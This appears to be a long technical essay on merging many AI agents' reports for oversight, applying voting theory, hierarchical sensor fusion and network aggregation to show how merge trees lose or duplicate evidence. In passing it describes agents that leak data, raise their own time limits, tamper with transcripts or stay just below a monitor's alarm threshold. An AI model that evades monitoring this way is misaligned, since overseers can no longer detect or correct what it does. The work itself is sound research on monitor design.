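Suppose that ten copies of a monitoring model read the same transcript, which contains a data leak, and each looks for a different kind of harm. A merge node that combines all their findings will report the leak even if only one copy detects it, but it will also report every copy's false alarms. A node that keeps only what all ten found will omit a leak that only one copy detected. Requiring agreement removes errors that differ between copies but keeps any that they all share.

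### Votes on connected questions

Majority votes can contradict one another even when every agent's own judgments are consistent. Suppose three monitoring agents must decide whether a file transfer was a data leak, meaning that the file was confidential and went to an outside server.

| | Did the file go outside? | Was it confidential? | Was it a leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
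| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each row is consistent, but the majority answers together imply both that a confidential file went outside and that there was no leak. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. If a merge node passes up only the last column, the overseer learns that most agents saw no leak, but not that most agents accepted each of the two facts that make up a leak, or that only one agent accepted both.

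The economist Franz Dietrich and the philosopher Christian List have analysed such problems mathematically. According to the description of their latest study in LMU's *How groups make good decisions* (2026), one way to resolve them is to vote on the key questions first and infer the rest. In the example, this premise-based procedure reports a leak.

The choice of procedure also affects accuracy. Suppose that the leak is real and that each agent has an independent 70 percent chance of judging each premise correctly. A single agent accepts both premises only 49 percent of the time. Three agents find the leak 49 percent of the time if they vote on the conclusion, but 61 percent of the time if they vote on each premise. If 1,000 agents vote on the conclusion, they find the leak only about a quarter of the time, because each agent is slightly more likely to be wrong than right about the conclusion.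 If they vote on each premise, they almost always find it.

The premise-based procedure can cause more false alarms in small groups. If the file went outside but was not confidential, three agents would wrongly report a leak 17 percent of the time by voting on the premises and 11 percent by voting on the conclusion. An overseer who fears a missed leak more than a false alarm should still prefer the premise-based procedure. But somebody must list the premises in advance, which is easier for a familiar kind of leak than for a new kind of misbehaviour.

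Dietrich and List find that no merging procedure meets every reasonable demand. When questions are connected, consistency, accuracy and resistance to manipulation often conflict. For numerical estimates they favour the median, the middle value when the estimates are ranked, because outliers and voters who exaggerate have little effect on it. The median is suitable for combining ten monitors' scores of how harmful one transfer was, but taking the median of 1,000 different agents' scores would hide the one agent that leaked data.

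### What a bare consensus hides

A report that "the agents agree that the repair works" omits how many agents disagreed, why they disagreed, and what caused the majority to agree.

An overseer who knows the size of the minority still needs a rough idea of how much disagreement is normal. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that 20 independent advisers who are each right 90 percent of the time will have at least two dissenters 61 percent of the time, although their majority is right more than 99.999 percent of the time. An overseer who investigated every split would therefore waste a lot of effort. Too little disagreement can be more worrying. Kohli's nine judges were all wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 questions, when fewer than one such question would be expected if the judges were independent.

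The minority's reasons can matter more than its size. If the 400 agents that found the repair to fail had all tested it on an older operating system, the overseer would learn that the repair works on newer systems and fails on older ones. The vote of 600 to 400 would be a poor summary of two correct findings. Reasons take more space than a count, so the report must be designed to include them.

Common causes of agreement are the hardest to see because a vote tally doesn't show them. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out that a failure shared by all agents looks the same to an overseer as genuine corroboration. A merge node could at least record which model each agent ran on, what material it had seen, and whether it had read the others' answers. An overseer who knew that all the agents approving a change ran on the same model would count their approvals as little more than one.

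Agreement is most useful when errors have separate causes. Running one model repeatedly is an easy way to remove random errors. For mistakes the model makes consistently, Gradient Institute recommends other methods, such as human review, fixed rules and models with different training. People's errors are also correlated, but Kohli estimates that ten people's answers to the same questions are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models' answers. For the software repair, an automated test, a model that reads the code and an engineer who tries the program would mostly fail for different reasons. If their errors were independent, their three votes would be worth more than those of 1,000 copies of one model whose errors had a correlation of 0.4.

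## What can oversight borrow from hierarchical sensor fusion?

Engineers were merging reports in tree-shaped networks long before language models existed. Sensor fusion combines readings from instruments such as radars, cameras or microphones into one estimate or decision. Battery-powered sensors use a lot of energy to transmit over long distances, so each may send a short message to a nearby node, which condenses the messages it receives and passes one on towards a centre. Mathematicians have worked out how much accuracy this process loses. Their theorems are far more exact than the experiments on AI summarisers, but the theorems rely on assumptions that AI outputs often violate.

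The field takes much of its vocabulary from the Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), a US defence group whose 1980s model of data fusion has levels for signals, objects, situations and threats. In the example of the 1,000 agents, a log entry that changes a time limit is a signal. "Agent 412 raised its own limit" describes an object, "40 agents on the same model did so" describes a situation, and a forecast of which other limits they may override describes a threat. A merging tree shortens text at every step, but it does not necessarily move up a level. Ten summaries of single agents can be merged into one that still describes ten separate agents, without anyone having looked for a situation.

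### Short messages and a fusion centre

Tenney and Sandell set up the basic problem of decentralised detection in 1981. Several sensors observe the same event, each sends a short message, and a fusion centre decides between two hypotheses. In oversight, the sensors could be monitoring programs that all read the same transcript. The hypotheses could be H₀, that nothing is wrong, and H₁, that the agent leaked data. The centre raises a false alarm if it reports a leak when H₀ is true, and misses a leak if it reports nothing when H₁ is true.

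The likelihood ratio of an observation is its probability under H₁ divided by its probability under H₀. Suppose a monitor rates 60 percent of leaks "high", but only 2 percent of harmless transcripts. A "high" rating then has a likelihood ratio of 30. If it rates 30 percent of leaks and 18 percent of harmless transcripts "medium", that rating has a ratio of 1.7. The remaining 10 percent of leaks and 80 percent of harmless transcripts are rated "low", which has a ratio of 0.125. A monitor that may send only one bit should set a threshold on the likelihood ratio, sending 1 for ratings above it and 0 for the rest. Engineers call this rule a likelihood-ratio quantiser. Such rules are optimal if the sensors' observations are conditionally independent, which means that once we know which hypothesis is true, one sensor's observation gives no further information about another's. The centre can then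 multiply the likelihood ratios of the messages it receives, or add their logarithms.

A designer who knows the form of the best rule must still choose a threshold for each sensor. The best threshold for one sensor depends on those of all the others, and solving for them together is hard even in networks of moderate size. Researchers therefore mostly study how fast the error rate falls as the number of sensors grows.

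### When a tree matches a flat network

In a flat network, every sensor reports directly to the centre. Tay, Tsitsiklis and Win (2008), in *Data Fusion Trees for Detection*, studied how much a tree loses by comparison. They used the Neyman-Pearson criterion, under which the designer caps the probability of a false alarm at some level α, such as 5 percent, and then makes the probability of a miss, β, as small as possible. With n sensors, β falls roughly like eᵍⁿ, where the error exponent g is the limit of

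(1/n) ln βₙ

as n grows. The exponent is negative, and the further below zero it is, the faster misses disappear.

For a flat network, the best exponent is

g = −max D(P₀‖P₁), with D(P₀‖P₁) = Σ P₀(y) ln(P₀(y)/P₁(y)).

P₀(y) and P₁(y) are the probabilities that a sensor sends message y under the two hypotheses, and the maximum runs over all the rules a sensor may use to choose its message. D, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how easy it is to tell the hypotheses apart. If each monitor sends one bit and is right 70 percent of the time under either hypothesis, D is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.3) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.7), or about 0.34. When there are many monitors, each additional one then cuts the probability of a miss by about 29 percent.

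If only the leaves of a tree (the sensors at the bottom) make observations, the tree cannot do better than a flat network, since the centre of the flat network could do all the merging itself. Tay and colleagues showed that the tree can do equally well, even if every intermediate node sends only one bit.

The simplest example has two relays, nodes that only merge and pass on what they receive, with half of the sensors under each. The centre reports a leak if either relay does. Each relay keeps its false-alarm probability below α/2, so the centre's stays below α. The centre misses a leak only if both relays miss it. Each relay misses with a probability of about e^(gn/2), because it acts as the centre of a flat network of n/2 sensors. The relays err independently, so the probability that both miss is about e^(gn/2) × e^(gn/2) = eᵍⁿ, the same as in a flat network of n sensors.

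The general theorem covers trees of any fixed depth, as long as the share of nodes that are leaves approaches 100 percent as the tree grows. Every leaf can use the same rule. Every other node averages the log-likelihood ratios it receives over all the leaves below it and sends 1 if the result exceeds a threshold, which can also be the same throughout the tree. The threshold is only slightly above the average expected when nothing is wrong. Such a low threshold would cause many false alarms in a small group of leaves, but random variation averages out in a large one. A leak then goes unreported only if the whole group happens to look normal. A single bit can be enough because a "0" from a large group is nearly as strong as the combined evidence of its leaves.

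The centre needs a more careful rule when there are many relays. If it reports a leak whenever any relay does, and 100 relays each raise a false alarm 1 percent of the time, the centre will raise a false alarm 63 percent of the time. Tay and colleagues use a similar argument to show that the simple rule from the two-relay example fails in larger trees, and that the centre must consider how many relays sent a 1.

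The tree in the 1,000-agent example does not meet the condition about leaves. With a fan-in of ten, 1,000 leaves need 111 merge nodes, so leaves make up only 90 percent of the tree, and adding agents does not raise that share. Tay and colleagues prove that a relay tree whose leaves do not dominate is strictly worse than a flat network if condensing the messages loses information. In one of their examples, each relay merges the bits of two sensors. For monitors that are right 70 percent of the time, the best one-bit rule for such pairs achieves 79 percent of the flat network's exponent. The same calculation for groups of ten gives 68 percent, so the tree would need almost 50 percent more monitors to make misses equally rare. Groups of ten do worse than pairs because each node must reduce ten verdicts to one bit, and the loss fades only when groups become very large.

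### Where the result stops

The theorem describes very large networks, and Tay and colleagues warn that a tree may need many more sensors than a flat network before the exponent predicts its error rate well. Suppose, for example, that 20 monitors, each right 70 percent of the time, report directly to a centre, which announces a leak if at least 11 of them report one. The centre raises a false alarm 1.7 percent of the time and misses 4.8 percent of leaks. If the monitors are instead split evenly between two relays, each relay reports a leak when at least seven of its ten monitors do, and the centre announces a leak when either relay reports one. The false-alarm rate is about the same, at 2.1 percent, but the centre misses 12.3 percent of leaks.

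The depth also has to stay fixed. In a chain, each node combines its own observation with a single message from the node before it, and errors become rarer much more slowly than in a flat network. The message stays equally short however much evidence it has to represent. Liu's agents formed a chain of this kind, passing on notes of at most 300 characters.

The choice of criterion also matters. Under a Bayesian criterion, the designer gives each hypothesis a prior probability and minimises the overall probability of error, so false alarms and misses must both become rare. The two-relay example no longer works. If the centre reports a leak when either relay does, a miss requires both relays to err but a false alarm requires only one, so only half of the sensors protect against false alarms. Requiring both relays to report a leak reverses the problem. Tay, Tsitsiklis and Win prove in *Bayesian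 Detection in Bounded Height Tree Networks* that the relays cannot fully make up for this by adjusting their thresholds.

Errors still fall exponentially under this criterion. If leaves dominate, a tree of depth h can achieve at least 1/2ʰ⁻¹ of the flat network's exponent. Tay and colleagues also calculated the exponent for trees with very large groups at the bottom, an odd fan-in of r at each level above, and a majority vote at every node. Such a tree achieves

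((r + 1)/(2r))ʰ⁻¹

of the flat exponent. The fraction in brackets is the share of a node's inputs that must be wrong for its majority to be wrong, and each extra level multiplies by it again.

| Fan-in above the bottom level | Depth 1 (flat) | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 67% | 44% |
| 9 | 100% | 56% | 31% |
| Very large | 100% | 50% | 25% |

For a fixed number of sensors, Tay and colleagues therefore suggest a high fan-in at the bottom level and a low fan-in, such as two, at the others. Majority voting is not always the best rule for such a tree, but in their example where it isn't, which has a fan-in of 45, shifting the threshold by one vote at every level above the bottom improved the exponent by only 0.2 percent.

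An overseer's situation may be closer to the Neyman-Pearson setting. An overseer who has time to check a few false alarms a week, and who fears a missed leak much more, wants to cap false alarms and miss as few leaks as possible. But the cap has to cover all the decisions together. If a tree raises a false alarm on 5 percent of days, the overseer will see about 18 a year, whereas the same rate for each of 1,000 agents would produce 50 a day.

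### Nine reviewers

Suppose nine reviewers, each right 70 percent of the time, independently judge whether a software repair works. A single majority vote of all nine is right 90.1 percent of the time. If the reviewers instead vote in three groups of three, and a second majority vote combines the groups' verdicts, the result is right 88.0 percent of the time.

Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2012), in *Error Probability Bounds for M-ary Relay Trees*, analyse trees of this kind. If each of three inputs is wrong with probability a, their majority is wrong with probability

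a³ + 3a²(1 − a).

Starting from 0.30, this gives 0.216 for a group of three and 0.120 for the final verdict. The loss comes from cases in which five reviewers are right and four are wrong. A flat vote always gets these cases right, but the tree gets them wrong when the four are split into pairs across two groups, as they are in 27 of the 126 possible arrangements. The tree can also reach the right answer when only four reviewers are right, but such cases are rarer when reviewers do better than chance.

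The gap in error rates widens with more reviewers:

| Reviewers | Flat majority vote | Majorities of three at every level |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 88.0% |
| 27 | 98.6% | 96.0% |

With 27 reviewers, the tree is wrong almost three times as often as the flat vote. Zhang and colleagues prove that as a tree with fixed fan-in grows deeper, its error probability still approaches zero, but more slowly than exponentially. Larger groups help because they make the tree shallower. With a fan-in of two and ties settled by coin toss, voting doesn't reduce the error probability, which stays at a² + a(1 − a) = a at every level.

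In a tree of depth 3 with a fan-in of ten, 216 wrong agents can outvote 784 that are right. This happens when six agents are wrong in each of six groups under each of six second-level nodes.

All of these losses come from the one-bit verdicts. If each group of three passed up its vote count instead, adding the counts at the second stage would give the right answer 90.1 percent of the time, the same as the flat vote. *Learning in Hierarchical Social Networks* (2012), which models agents who report to supervisors, covers the cases in between, where each message can take more than two values, but only a limited number, and works out how the error exponent depends on that number.

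Some trees cannot be shallow. In companies and military hierarchies, two examples mentioned in *Detection Performance in Balanced Binary Relay Trees with Node and Link Failures* (2012), each person can supervise only so many others, so a larger organisation needs more levels. For trees with a fan-in of two and a better rule than coin tosses, Zhang and colleagues found that messages lost on the way up do not change how fast errors fall, provided that losses become rare quickly enough towards the top. A message lost near the top takes many sensors' evidence with it. By the same reasoning, a merge node near the top of an oversight tree needs to be more reliable than one at the bottom, although better models at the bottom may still improve the summaries more than better models at the top.

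### Double counting

The calculations so far assume that no piece of evidence reaches the centre twice. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes three ways streams of measurements can overlap. Two streams may share a source of noise, they may use the same map or prior assumption, or one may already include measurements from the other. A centre that treats overlapping streams as independent becomes too confident.

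A merging tree for AI agents can overlap in all these ways. Suppose one merge node receives the leaking agent's log, another receives a monitor's alert about the leak, and a third receives a message from a different agent that mentions it. The top node then gets three reports of the same leak, and it might wrongly conclude that there were three leaks or that three independent witnesses confirm one.

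The effect on precision is easy to calculate for a numerical estimate. Suppose two merge nodes estimate when the leak began, and each estimate has a variance of 4, which corresponds to a typical error of two minutes. If the errors are independent, combining the estimates gives a variance of

1/(1/4 + 1/4) = 2,

or a typical error of 1.4 minutes. If the second node copied its estimate from the first, the variance is still 4. A top node that assumed independence would claim a variance of 2 in both cases.

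Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann developed covariance intersection in the 1990s for estimates whose errors may be related in ways nobody knows. For two estimates x₁ and x₂ of one quantity, with variances P₁ and P₂, the method chooses a weight w between 0 and 1 and calculates

1/P = w/P₁ + (1 − w)/P₂

x = P(wx₁/P₁ + (1 − w)x₂/P₂).

If both variances are 4, P is 4 for every w, so two reports never look more precise than one. This is correct if one report copies the other, but too cautious if they are independent. Even if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of the two estimates has a variance of 3. *State Estimation* (2026) calls the method's results pessimistic because it treats all sources as fully correlated and cannot benefit from whatever independent information they contain.

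For a single quantity, covariance intersection can do no better than keep the more precise report. It is more useful when each report is more precise about a different quantity. Suppose one report gives the start time of the leak with a variance of 1 and the end time with a variance of 9, and the other does the reverse. With equal weights, the fused estimate has a variance of 1.8 for both times. Assuming independence would give 0.9. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) describes this wider margin as deliberate because it prevents overconfidence when the correlation is unknown.

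Designers often know something about how sources overlap and would like to use that knowledge. Ajgl and Straka's *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* (2024) describes methods for wholly unknown correlation as mature and various cases of partial knowledge as active areas of research. *Split Covariance Intersection with Correlated Components for Distributed Estimation* (2024), for example, develops a method that uses every part of the error whose structure is known and makes conservative assumptions only about the rest.

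Covariance intersection needs numbers with variances, so it cannot merge two paragraphs about a data leak. Its principle carries over, though this is an inference and not a claim from the robotics literature. A merge node should count overlapping reports as one piece of evidence until there is reason to treat them as separate. Provenance can show whether they are. If three reports trace back to the same transfer, the top node can count one leak. The record also has to show which agents had read each other's messages, because an agent that repeats a claim produces a new raw output without adding evidence.

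*Principles of Robot Autonomy* also recommends that nodes exchange innovations where they can. An innovation is the difference between what a node measured and what it expected to measure, and innovations are closer to independent than full estimates are. In a merging tree, a node could report what it has found since its last report instead of restating its overall conclusion. The overseer would then be less likely to mistake a repeated conclusion for new confirmation.

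### Which assumptions hold for AI outputs?

Decentralised detection assumes that all the sensors observe the same event, but in the example of 1,000 agents only one agent leaked data. Suppose a monitor checks each agent, catches 95 percent of leaks and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of harmless runs. It flags an average of 10 agents on a day without a leak and 10.9 on a day with one. The count varies randomly by about 3 from day to day, so a centre that received only the count could hardly tell the two days apart, and adding more agents would make this harder. The theorems are therefore of little use for finding one bad agent among many, which requires escalation. They are relevant when several monitors read one transcript, or when the question concerns all the agents, such as whether a new model version raises its time limits more often than the old one.

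A likelihood ratio also requires two known hypotheses. Builders can estimate P₀ from their many ordinary runs, and they can estimate P₁ for familiar kinds of misbehaviour by simulating cases, but they have no P₁ for misbehaviour that nobody has thought of. METR's early sweep for deception, for example, missed the falsified command results. A program can still flag whatever is improbable under P₀ alone, but much of what it flags will be harmless, and it will miss harmful habits that have become common.

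Merging also requires accurate error rates. *A Fundamental Limit of Distributed Hypothesis Testing Under Memoryless Quantization* (İnan, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2022) studies a network in which each node knows its own two distributions and sends a score, and the centre adds up the scores without checking them. This simple arrangement works well if every node has its distributions right. But suppose 100 nodes each report a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent when the real rate is 1 percent. Based on the reported rate, a centre that acts on any alarm should get a false one on about 10 percent of occasions, but it would actually get one on 63 percent. A language model's error rate varies with the task and can change whenever the developer updates the model, so measuring it once is not enough. Roboticists handle a similar problem by continually comparing the errors they observe with the errors their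 estimates predict. A persistent mismatch means that the designer has overlooked a correlation, a timing error or a source of noise. Overseers could check their merge nodes' stated confidence in the same way, using cases whose outcome is already known.

Sensor engineers can at least partly control whether their sensors' observations are independent. İnan and colleagues assume that the designer has placed the sensors so that their observations are at least approximately independent. Little was known about correlated observations as late as 2010, when *High-Rate Quantization for the Neyman-Pearson Detection of Hidden Markov Processes* (Villard, Bianchi and colleagues) analysed one such case. It proved that misses still become exponentially rarer with more observations, but it assumes a known pattern of dependence in which the influence of distant observations fades quickly. Errors that AI systems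 share because of similar training do not fade with distance, since two copies of a model at opposite ends of a merging tree are as alike as two neighbours. Rearranging the tree therefore cannot recover information that a flat vote among the same copies would lack.

Unlike a thermometer, an AI agent can take the monitoring into account, as the agents that tampered with their transcripts showed. P₁ may then change in response to the rule that the designer derived from it. For example, an agent that has learned that a monitor raises an alarm at ten outside transfers an hour can make nine. Thresholds from the theorems are therefore least trustworthy against deliberate evasion. Nodes that send false reports need different defences, which designers of computer networks have studied.

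Finally, Tay and colleagues assume that every message arrives intact and uses a fixed set of symbols whose meanings the designer has set in advance. Merge nodes that write prose have no agreed meanings, so one node may call a transfer "serious" because it broke a rule and another because the files were valuable. The node above cannot compare or add the two reports. Anthropic's usage reports partly solve this by assigning each user's activity to a defined tier of harm. A merge node could likewise fill in fixed fields, such as how many agents did something, how many it checked and where the data went, and use prose only for the rest.

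### Longer reports for unusual cases

The theorems show what is possible with one-bit messages, but few oversight systems are so limited. Villard and colleagues calculated that when each sensor rounds its observation to one of N levels and N is large, the loss in the error exponent shrinks in proportion to 1/N², so doubling the number of levels cuts the loss to a quarter. A merge node that grades its evidence on a ten-point scale is therefore likely to preserve much more information than one that answers yes or no, and its message will be barely longer, as long as every node uses the scale in the same way.

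Reports also don't need to be the same length. İnan and colleagues limit only the average number of bits that a node sends when nothing is wrong. Their example is a car that uses messages from other vehicles to warn of collisions. In an emergency, nodes may exceed the usual limit because detecting the danger matters more than saving capacity. Suppose a merge node writes 50 words about an ordinary group of agents and 2,000 words about a suspicious one. If one group in 100 is suspicious, the average report is only about 70 words long. If all reports had the same length, the group with the data leak would get no more space than the 99 groups in which nothing happened. The node must recognise that a group is suspicious before it can write more about it, so this does not help with scattered cases that look trivial individually.

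### A shallower tree for 1,000 agents

Wide groups at the bottom can help with scattered cases. A model with room for a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, can read the complete outputs of 75 agents if each is 10,000 words long. Fourteen first-level nodes could read the outputs of all 1,000 agents, about 71 agents each, and a single node could merge their reports. The tree would have a depth of 2 instead of 3, and more than 98 percent of its nodes would be leaves.

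The change makes the overseer much more likely to hear about the raised time limits. With groups of ten, and nodes that mention the behaviour only if at least two of their inputs show it, the chance was 31 percent. With groups of 71, 78 percent of the first-level nodes would mention it, and the top node would almost certainly pass it on.

This design is an inference from theorems about sensors and an invented rule for summarisers. A sensor relay adds up 71 numbers as reliably as ten, but a language model may read 71 long records less reliably than ten, which could erase some of the gain. A builder could test this by placing the same known cases in small and large groups and counting how many the nodes report.

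## What can oversight borrow from data aggregation in computer networks?

Sensor networks also compute simpler results than whether a target is present, such as the number of working sensors or the highest room temperature in a building. Computer scientists call merging such readings as they travel through a network "in-network aggregation". They have worked out which results a tree can compute exactly, which helps in deciding what a merge node should pass up.

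Madden, Franklin and colleagues described an early general-purpose design for data aggregation in *TAG* (2002), short for Tiny Aggregation. Condensing readings inside the network saved energy because sending one bit used as much energy as running 800 computing instructions.

### Queries and partial results

A user writes a query at a base station, and the network passes it down a tree to every sensor. The answers then travel back up. To count the sensors, each sensor at the bottom sends a 1. Every node above adds up its children's numbers, adds 1 for itself and sends the total up.

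The message that a node sends up is a partial state, which need not look like the final answer. Madden and colleagues split each calculation into three functions. The first turns a single reading into a partial state, the second merges two partial states, and the third turns the last partial state into the answer. For an average, a reading x becomes the pair (x, 1), and merging adds the pairs:

(S₁, C₁) and (S₂, C₂) become (S₁ + S₂, C₁ + C₂).

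The base station divides the final sum by the final count. Passing up averages instead would give the wrong result whenever groups differ in size. If 5 of 10 agents in one group raised their time limits and none of 90 did in another, the average of the two rates, 50 and 0 percent, is 25 percent. Adding the pairs (5, 10) and (0, 90) gives (5, 100), which is the correct rate of 5 percent.

Madden and colleagues classify results by the size of the partial state they require. It is smallest for distributive results, where each node passes up the same kind of number that the user asked for. For algebraic results, such as the average, the partial state differs in form from the final result but has a fixed size. For holistic results, it grows with the amount of data, so merging saves nothing. The table applies these classes to an overseer's questions, and its last column shows how much communication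 each type of result required in a simulated network of 2,500 sensors.

| Question | Class | What each node passes up | Do duplicates change the result? | Bytes sent per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many agents raised their limits? (count) | Distributive | The count so far | Yes | 5,000 |
| How severe was the worst case? (maximum) | Distributive | The highest score so far | No | 5,000 |
| What was the average score? (mean) | Algebraic | A sum and a count | Yes | 10,000 |
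| What was the middle score? (exact median) | Holistic | Every score | Yes | 90,000 |
| How many different servers did agents contact? (distinct count) | Unique | Each different server, once | No | 73,000 |

Computing the median took as much communication as sending every reading to the base station. Counting the distinct readings took almost as much because few sensors had the same reading.

The amount of data sent matters much less in AI oversight than in computer networks. A program at the top of the tree can easily receive 1,000 harm scores and compute their exact median. Merge nodes have to condense prose because a person or model must read it, but they have little reason to condense numbers before the last step.

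Madden and colleagues also separate summary results, such as counts and averages, which describe all the readings, from exemplary results, such as the maximum and the median, which return a particular reading. The difference matters when reports go missing. Suppose one of the ten second-level nodes in the 1,000-agent tree fails and its 100 agents drop out. If those agents resemble the rest, reports from the other 900 will still show that about 4 percent raised their limits. But there is a one in ten chance that the data leak was in the missing group, in which case the maximum would not reveal it.

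A count with a denominator, such as "36 of 900 agents", at least shows that some agents are missing from the result. In *TAG*, a sensor that cannot measure what the query asks for marks the value as missing, so nobody mistakes it for zero.

Users can also ask to see only groups that pass a threshold, and the network saves energy if nodes apply the threshold early. This is safe only if later reports cannot reverse the outcome. If the user wants groups whose maximum is below 50, a node that receives a reading of 60 can drop the group. If the user wants groups whose maximum is above 50, a node whose readings are all 30 or lower must still pass its result on, because a higher value may arrive from elsewhere. Similarly, a merge node applies a count threshold too early if it drops a behaviour because only one of its ten agents showed it. This is how the tree lost the 4 percent pattern in the earlier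 calculation.

### A median of medians

Suppose nine agents in three groups inspect a program, and each reports 1 for "no fault" or 9 for "fault". Their reports are {1, 1, 9}, {1, 1, 9} and {9, 9, 9}. The group medians are 1, 1 and 9, and the median of those is 1, so the merged result is "no fault". But five of the nine agents reported a fault, so the median of all nine reports is 9.

The result also depends on how the reports are grouped. The same nine reports arranged as {1, 1, 1}, {1, 9, 9} and {9, 9, 9} have group medians of 1, 9 and 9, and the median of those is 9, which is correct. An overseer who saw only the merged report could not tell which arrangement had produced it.

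Sending two counts up the tree solves the problem. The groups in the first arrangement send (2, 1), (2, 1) and (0, 3), which add up to four reports of no fault and five of a fault. The totals would be the same in any other arrangement. Counts also work for longer scales. If a program scores harm in whole numbers from 0 to 100, each node can send up 101 counts, one per score, and the top node can find the exact median.

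Prose summaries generally have no such remedy. A node that reports "most agents found no fault" is sending the next level the verbal equivalent of its group's median. A broader question, such as "What was the most important thing the agents did?", is holistic, because a node that sees only its own group cannot determine which observations it can safely drop.

### Summaries with a guaranteed error

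When exact results need too much data, a small summary can approximate them, but the errors may grow as nodes merge summaries. In *Mergeable Summaries* (2012), Agarwal, Cormode and colleagues studied how to prevent this. They call a method mergeable if any two summaries with error at most ε can be merged into one summary of the combined data that stays within the same error and size limits. These limits then hold after any number of merges, in a tree of any shape. In one earlier method for medians, a single merge could double the error. Designers using such methods had to know the number of merging rounds in advance and make the first summaries more precise to compensate.

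One of their examples is a method for finding the most common items in a collection using at most k counters. Suppose programs label each action an agent takes, and each node may keep two counters. The first node has seen five file edits and three tests, and the second has seen four file edits and two time-limit increases. Adding the counts gives nine edits, three tests and two time-limit increases, which takes three counters, one too many. The method subtracts the third-largest count, 2, from all three and drops any that reach zero. That leaves a count of seven for edits and one for tests.

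The node can also calculate how wrong these numbers may be. If n is the number of items and n̂ is the sum of the remaining counters, no count is too low by more than

(n − n̂)/(k + 1),

which is (14 − 8)/3 = 2 here. A reader of the report would know that any behaviour missing from it happened at most twice, as the raised limits did.

With n labels and k counters, the error never exceeds n/(k + 1). If each of 1,000 agents contributes one label, 25 counters are enough to keep a behaviour shared by 40 agents in the report. Guaranteeing the same for a single data leak would take 1,000 counters, or one per agent. If each agent contributes 100 labels, even the behaviour shared by 40 agents would need 2,500 counters. Methods of this kind can guarantee that common behaviours are reported, but an overseer needs escalation for rare events.

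Agarwal and colleagues also have a mergeable method for medians. In its simplest form, a node takes two equally large samples, sorts their values together and keeps either the odd-numbered or the even-numbered values, depending on a coin toss. Each kept value then counts double. A merge can shift the result slightly, but the coin toss makes upward and downward shifts equally likely, so they tend to cancel out. With an error of 1 percent, the reported median of 1,000 scores would rank between 490th and 510th. If the agents were almost evenly split, that could still be the wrong verdict.

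The guarantee keeps errors from growing when summaries are merged, but it does not reduce them. *Storyboard* (2020), a paper on combining stored summaries, gives an example in which each summary covers five minutes and has an error of 12 percent. Merging twelve of them to cover an hour leaves the guaranteed error at 12 percent, while a single larger summary of the hour could be more accurate.

A free-text summary has no guaranteed error bound ε. A builder can plant cases in test reports and measure how often a language model keeps them, but the result is an average over the test material. After three merges, nobody can put an upper limit on how many cases the text leaves out, and merging the reports in a different order or grouping might have produced a different text.

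### Reports that arrive twice

In a tree, one failed link cuts off everything below it. In *Synopsis Diffusion for Robust Aggregation in Sensor Networks*, Nath, Gibbons and colleagues (2004) had each sensor send its report to several parent nodes, so that copies travel to the base station by different routes. In their calculation, each message has a 10 percent chance of being lost at each of ten levels. With one parent per node, about 65 percent of readings fail to arrive. With two parents the share falls below 10 percent, and with three, below 1 percent. With three levels instead of ten, the same formula gives 27, 3 and 0.3 percent for one, two and three parents.

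Sending copies would inflate an ordinary count. Nath and colleagues therefore use synopses, which are small digests that stay the same however often a reading arrives and in whatever order. They prove that a method has this property if, and only if, it passes four checks:

1. readings that count as duplicates produce the same synopsis;
2. merging A with B gives the same result as merging B with A;
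3. when a node merges three synopses, it does not matter which two it merges first;
4. merging a synopsis with itself changes nothing.

Averaging passes the second and fourth checks but fails the third. The readings 2, 4 and 36 average 14, but in Nath and colleagues' example, averaging two pairs of them and then averaging the results gives 11 or 19.5, depending on which reading is in both pairs.

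Their method for counting uses coin tosses. Each agent that raised its limit would toss a coin until it came up heads, then set one bit in a row of zeros to 1, choosing the position by the number of tosses. About half of the agents would set the first bit, a quarter the second, and so on. To merge two rows, a node sets a bit to 1 if it is 1 in either of them, so a second copy has no effect. If the first remaining zero is in position i, the estimated count is

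2ⁱ⁻¹/0.77351.

For 40 agents, the first zero is often in the sixth position, which gives an estimate of 41. If it falls in the seventh by chance, the estimate is 83, so Nath and colleagues suggest averaging the positions from several independent rows.

Sensors need this kind of approximation because their messages are so small, 30 bytes by default in *TAG*. Merge nodes for AI agents can instead send up a list of case numbers and remove repeats. This method passes all four checks, gives an exact count and provides provenance.

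The first check is the hard one for AI outputs, because a program would treat three reports of one leak as three different texts. The reports need a shared case number before they reach a merge node. Even case numbers would not correct most of the excess in METR's message database, because that excess probably came from failed posts rather than duplicates.

A language model that merges prose might fail any of the checks. If it receives two copies of a report that one agent leaked data, it could write that two agents did. Builders can test for such failures by shuffling the reports, regrouping them or repeating one, and comparing the results. Sending reports through two nodes that run on the same model may help less than Nath and colleagues' formula suggests, because the formula assumes that the nodes lose reports independently.

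Nath and colleagues also show how to draw a fair random sample through a network in which the same record can arrive more than once. Every record gets a random number, and each node removes repeats and passes on the K records with the highest numbers, so no summariser's opinion of what is important affects the choice. If K is 100, the overseer of 1,000 agents receives 100 full records and has about a 99 percent chance of seeing at least one raised time limit, but only a 10 percent chance of seeing the data leak.

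### False reports

*Resilient Aggregation in Sensor Networks* (Wagner, 2004) gives the example of a building where the air conditioning turns on when the average of many temperature sensors gets too high. An occupant who wants a cooler building can hold a cigarette lighter under one sensor. A single reading that is nδ degrees too high raises the average of n sensors by δ degrees.

One false report can move a sum, a minimum or a maximum without limit. A count is safer, because k false reports can change it by at most k if the program rejects any contribution other than 0 or 1. The median stays within the range of the honest reports as long as fewer than half are false. If 999 agents truthfully report that they worked for ten minutes and one reports a million, the mean is about 1,010 minutes and the median is still ten. This protection sacrifices fairly little accuracy. When nobody cheats and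 the errors follow a bell curve, the median's typical error is about 25 percent larger than the mean's.

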